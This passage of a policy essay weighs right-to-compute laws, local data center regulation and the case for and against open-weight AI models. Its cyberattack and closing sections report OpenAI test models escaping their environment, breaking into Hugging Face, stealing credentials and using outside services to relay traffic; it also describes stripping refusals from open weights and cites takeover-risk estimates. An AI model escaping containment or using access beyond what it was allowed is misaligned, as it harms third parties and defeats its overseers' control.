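But a state right-to-compute law could not prevent many of the dangers that supporters cite. Barkley calls a right to compute a "firewall" and gives as an example President Biden's executive order on AI, which set thresholds based on computing power. No state statute could have blocked a federal order. He and Chinault also point to California's SB 1047 and Colorado's AI Act, but both came from state legislatures. If California had passed a right-to-compute act first, its lawmakers could still have passed SB 1047 and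 stated that it prevailed over the earlier act.

### Data centers and local government

The other main objection is that the Act benefits data center developers most, at the expense of the towns where they want to build. In Yellowstone County, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview. Residents worried about water and electricity rates, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any data center. County officials were unsure whether the Act let them regulate the project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," commission chair Mark Morse told Vanderby (2026) in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*.

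Other officials have regulated data centers anyway. Missoula County's commissioners unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on data center proposals in July 2026 (Amestoy, 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*). In November they told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). The Act has not prevented local regulation, but it has made some officials hesitate and exposed others to the risk of a lawsuit.

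Some supporters openly want this effect. The Reason Foundation's testimony, *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026), welcomed the bill as a way to challenge data center moratoriums and special energy rules. The foundation also wanted to narrow the nuisance exception so that a town could not approve a data center and then call it a nuisance after an election. Barkley argues that states with such laws will compete better for data center projects.

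Barkley and Chinault answer the objection by saying that the right also belongs to ordinary people. They mention phones, laptops and home servers, and warn that limits on computing could force people to rely on centralized cloud providers. The law's text does cover all of these devices. But many governments are trying to restrict data centers and few are trying to restrict laptops, so the law is most likely to matter for data centers in the near future.

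The first known lawsuit under the Act fits that prediction, although the plaintiff is a small local company. In October 2026 Missoula's city council broadened its definition of a data center to close what city staff called a "loophole", according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026). The old rules allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a building. CubCloud AI had complied, using about 20 percent of its space for computing, according to *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (MATR, 2026). The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of floor area, and CubCloud says this prevents it from expanding.

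CubCloud sued on November 4, represented by the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group from Arizona. Dave Roland, one of the institute's lawyers, argued that a rule broad enough to cover CubCloud can't be narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city attorney said the city would defend the ordinance if CubCloud served it with the suit. No ruling had emerged by early December.

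Roland has a good argument from the text, since the city could limit noise or power use directly. But zoning normally regulates whole categories of land use. A city can keep slaughterhouses out of a neighborhood without proving that each one would be a nuisance, and courts usually require only a reasonable basis for the rule. If CubCloud wins, data centers will have stronger protection against Montana's zoning laws than almost any other business.

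## Scale and misuse: how an AI model differs from a gun

A government that wanted to restrict open-weight models would most likely cite misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute attacked the gun analogy on these grounds in *Balance of terror*, published by Open Forum in August 2026. He was responding to a publicity campaign by Mark Zuckerberg, who argues that people with equally capable AI will keep one another in check. Wroe compared this argument to the gun-rights saying that it takes a good guy with a gun to stop a bad one, and asked readers to imagine giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good people shoot better.

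Wroe mainly doubts that such a balance would be stable. Cold War strategists spent careers working out how two nuclear powers could deter each other, and he sees little reason to expect billions of players to manage it. Even if they did, a period of severe cyberattacks might come first. He wants elected governments to regulate access to the most capable models, not to monopolize AI, and he accuses Zuckerberg's side of pretending that the only alternative to open distribution is authoritarian control.

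### What gun research can show

Wroe says gun death statistics count against the saying, but he doesn't cite any. The closest test comes from "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria, and so let more law-abiding people carry guns in public. The research organization RAND has reviewed studies of these laws for a decade. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported "supportive" evidence, its highest rating, that the laws increase firearm violence. The fifth and final edition of the review, published in January, draws on 207 studies (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that this edition gives the same rating to evidence that the laws increase homicides and violent crime overall.

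Not everyone accepts this. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a 2022 review of studies that compare each state with a weighted mix of similar states, found inconsistent evidence on whether looser carry laws increase violence. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, the gun-rights writer Lee Williams objects that Arnold Ventures, a foundation he considers anti-gun, pays for RAND's work. The funding is a reason to check RAND's methods, but it doesn't show the finding is wrong. A more serious limit is that researchers know little about defensive gun use, where the benefits would appear.

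Even if RAND is right, we can infer very little about AI from its finding. A model can help fix the security flaw that another model would exploit, while a gun can't repair the weaknesses an attacker uses. Having a gun at hand can also turn a bar argument into a shooting, but few cyberattacks start on impulse. RAND studied crime, so its results don't show whether armed citizens deter tyranny. They do weaken the assumption that wider access must reduce harm because most owners are law-abiding.

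### Where the comparison breaks down

Someone has to make and sell each gun, which gives the government a chance to check the buyer. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides. A file of model weights costs almost nothing to copy, and no dealer checks who receives the copies. Cheap copies help a small hospital as much as a criminal, but this difference from guns supports the critics' argument about misuse.

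Critics of open weights can also point out that nobody can recall a released model. Even the industry's letter in support of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta and many other companies signed it on July 24. A court can order a dangerous person to give up their guns, and the police can look for them. The same order would achieve little against a file that the person can copy onto a memory stick. Supporters of open weights value this permanence because it also stops officials from taking a model away for bad reasons.

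Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals cheaply. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of such altered models are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer therefore has to judge a model by what it can do without its refusals. OpenAI did so before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, but DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similar models without publishing comparable tests. Removable refusals are another point in the critics' favor, although they make an open-weight model more like a gun, which also works for whoever holds it. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can turn a user away.

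A gunman can attack only the people within range, while one person with enough compute can run many copies of a model against many targets at once. Defenders also benefit from scale, since a single fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly people write and install fixes.

Nearly all uses of a general-purpose model are peaceful, and this is the difference from guns that most favors open release. The letter's signatories mention factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and Wroe himself calls AI a possible godsend. Users of a popular model would lose far more from a ban than most gun owners would lose from a ban on one type of rifle. A model that millions of people use for schoolwork is also hard to classify as one of the "dangerous and unusual" weapons that governments may prohibit.

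### An illustration: ten attackers among 10 million users

Suppose that 10 million people download a model and that one in a million of them is malicious. These numbers are invented, but they show what the dispute depends on. They give ten attackers:

- If each attacker does $1 million of damage, the total is $10 million, or one dollar per user. Almost any benefit from the model would outweigh that.
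- If each does $10 billion of damage, the total is $100 billion, or $10,000 per user. Few models would be worth it.

A defense that stops nine attacks in ten cuts both totals by 90 percent. That may be good enough for theft, but not where a single success would be a catastrophe. If each of the ten attacks independently has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is still about 10 percent. If the same share of Wroe's 8.3 billion people were malicious, there would be 8,300 attackers, and a defense that stopped 99 percent of them would let 83 through.

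Good users outnumber bad users by a million to one, but this helps only if the good users do something that makes attacks fail. Most people who use a model to draft letters don't make anyone safer. On the other hand, only additional harm counts against open release, so the total should exclude damage that an attacker could have done with a search engine or a hosted model.

### Cyberattacks

Zuckerberg's case is strongest on cybersecurity. In Meta's August essay, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he says, people would use it to find and fix flaws, including those in the many small systems that no security team looks after. He compares this to open source software, which he considers more secure because more people can inspect it. He expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code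 verifiably secure. Wroe replies that the open source comparison concerns accidental bugs, while security experts worry about people who use a model to attack on purpose.

Zuckerberg's example is an AI system's break-in at Hugging Face between July 9 and July 13, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The system took about 17,600 actions, and most failed, but it replaced failed attempts so quickly that it found a way through. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

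Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyze the record of the attack. They first tried hosted frontier models, but these blocked the requests because the record contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the record on the company's systems. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities, but the company describes using GLM-5.2 for analysis.

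On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on hacking problems, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. No open-weight model took part in the attack, and no person intended it.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can restrict, and that keeping weights private does not prevent serious accidents. It does not show how often people would misuse an equally capable open model. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber capabilities. Such programs could solve the problem of refusals without open weights,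 but only for defenders the provider has approved, preferably before an attack.

The signatories of the industry letter make Zuckerberg's point more generally, arguing that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to threats. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November 2, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349 in its public ledger.

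*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down VulnCheck's count of the public flaws, which comes to 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers, and the ledger listed only another 217, about 4 percent of the total, as fixed. The number of fixes rose by 15 in the two months before November. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they described no vulnerability, and confirmed only six, all minor.

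The ledger leaves out many repairs because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them there, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic, so many of the unfixed ones may matter little.

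AI could eventually write the fixes as well, but it wasn't reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, though newer models may do better.

Glasswing is a restricted program, so its results don't directly test open release. They suggest that large companies can scale up their defenses, while volunteers who maintain free software struggle to keep up. This complicates Zuckerberg's argument, because the small, neglected systems he hopes open models will protect have the fewest people to fix them. If everyone had a model that was good at finding flaws, attackers could learn of a flaw as early as the volunteer who has to repair it.

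### Biological weapons

Wroe argues that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats" from his strategy, and that a strategy needing an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either. Zuckerberg's essay contains no outright exemption. He writes that strategies vary by threat, but he lists bioterrorism among the threats that society should meet by giving defenders more power and resources than attackers.

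Zuckerberg's proposals on biology, however, don't depend on ordinary people having capable models. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models, governments to control the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, and regulators to approve new treatments faster. Wroe is therefore wrong about the wording but mostly right about the substance. Zuckerberg has good reason to treat the two risks differently, since a software company can send a fix to millions of machines, while a vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before anyone can receive it.

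Zuckerberg's proposal to reduce risks in the models is hard to combine with open release, because people who have the weights can remove the refusals. Developers can also leave dangerous virology data out of training. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, suggests that this and similar measures might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. According to the post, rules that make companies check who orders synthetic DNA and what they order would probably help more, and strict screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs. Özcan and colleagues also want tighter screening. The critics and Zuckerberg largely agree on screening, since it restricts materials rather than models.

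Zuckerberg is less worried than Wroe partly because people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He suggests there may be too little money in it. That record is reassuring only if would-be attackers lacked motivation rather than skill, because a capable model could supply some of the skill. Zuckerberg says society should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

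### Would a small disaster come first?

Waiting for open models to cause harm before restricting them makes sense if the first harms are small. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that they will be. He expects open release of ever stronger models to prove unsustainable, but he opposes putting political effort into a ban now. He thinks voters resent the burden of preparing for a disaster and then demand drastic action once one has begun. He predicts that criminals will use open models to hack companies, perhaps doing billions of dollars in damage, and that governments would then ban such models long before the internet collapsed.

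He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects an early AI-assisted attack to kill very few people and frighten governments into acting. The letter's signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", although they don't discuss biological weapons. Many of them sell the chips and cloud services that customers use to run open models.

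Alexander gives the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attacks while AI makes them only slightly more dangerous, and the first warning could be a catastrophe. He replies that better tools would probably lead to more attempts as well as deadlier ones, and that hacking alone should alarm governments enough.

Neither reply addresses the problem of recall. A ban can stop the next release, but it can't delete the models that people already have. This matters little if those models are only slightly dangerous, but a great deal if one release is harmless and the next can help an amateur start a pandemic, because the ban then comes one release too late. Governments sometimes act before a disaster, as the June order against Claude Fable showed, but that order worked only because Anthropic still controlled the model.

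Alexander also relies on the gap between open and closed models. He says the best open models trail the closed frontier by about six months, which would give companies and governments time to see a danger and prepare. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months. Özcan and colleagues put it at about 15 percent in performance, an older figure that can't be converted into months. None of these figures measures hacking or biology separately, and the gap is wider if one counts unreleased models, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

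If open models lag by three to six months, they should match GPT-5.6 Sol by January 2027 at the latest. Six months is useful to a large company that can patch its own products, but much less useful to volunteer maintainers, judging by the only 217 fixes in Glasswing's ledger after seven months.

### Accepting deaths now to reduce a larger risk

The LessWrong author accepts much of the critics' case on biology but doubts that people should campaign against open release. The author estimates that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over many possible outcomes, most of which involve no pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the author thinks these releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.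 An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the 100,000 estimate requires a larger increase or some worse pandemics.

The author weighs this against the risk that people lose control of far more powerful AI. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study and modify models, which could help them make later systems safer. They also show the public what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average. That is about 1.7 billion people, so open release would make up for a year's deaths if it reduced that number by only 0.006 percent.

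The argument is fragile for the same reason, since an equally tiny increase in the larger risk would reverse the conclusion, and nobody can measure effects that small. One commenter found little evidence that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and said the researchers mostly worked with smaller models, which are less dangerous to release. Another pointed out that open weights give nearly the best available capabilities to governments that probably could not build a frontier model themselves, such as North Korea's. The author agreed that the benefits were quite uncertain.

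The author doesn't recommend releasing such models, and calls it an aggressive act for a company to do so on its own authority. The author would also oppose open release once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and used accounts on other companies' services to relay traffic and store data. A model surviving on its own would need to do much the same.
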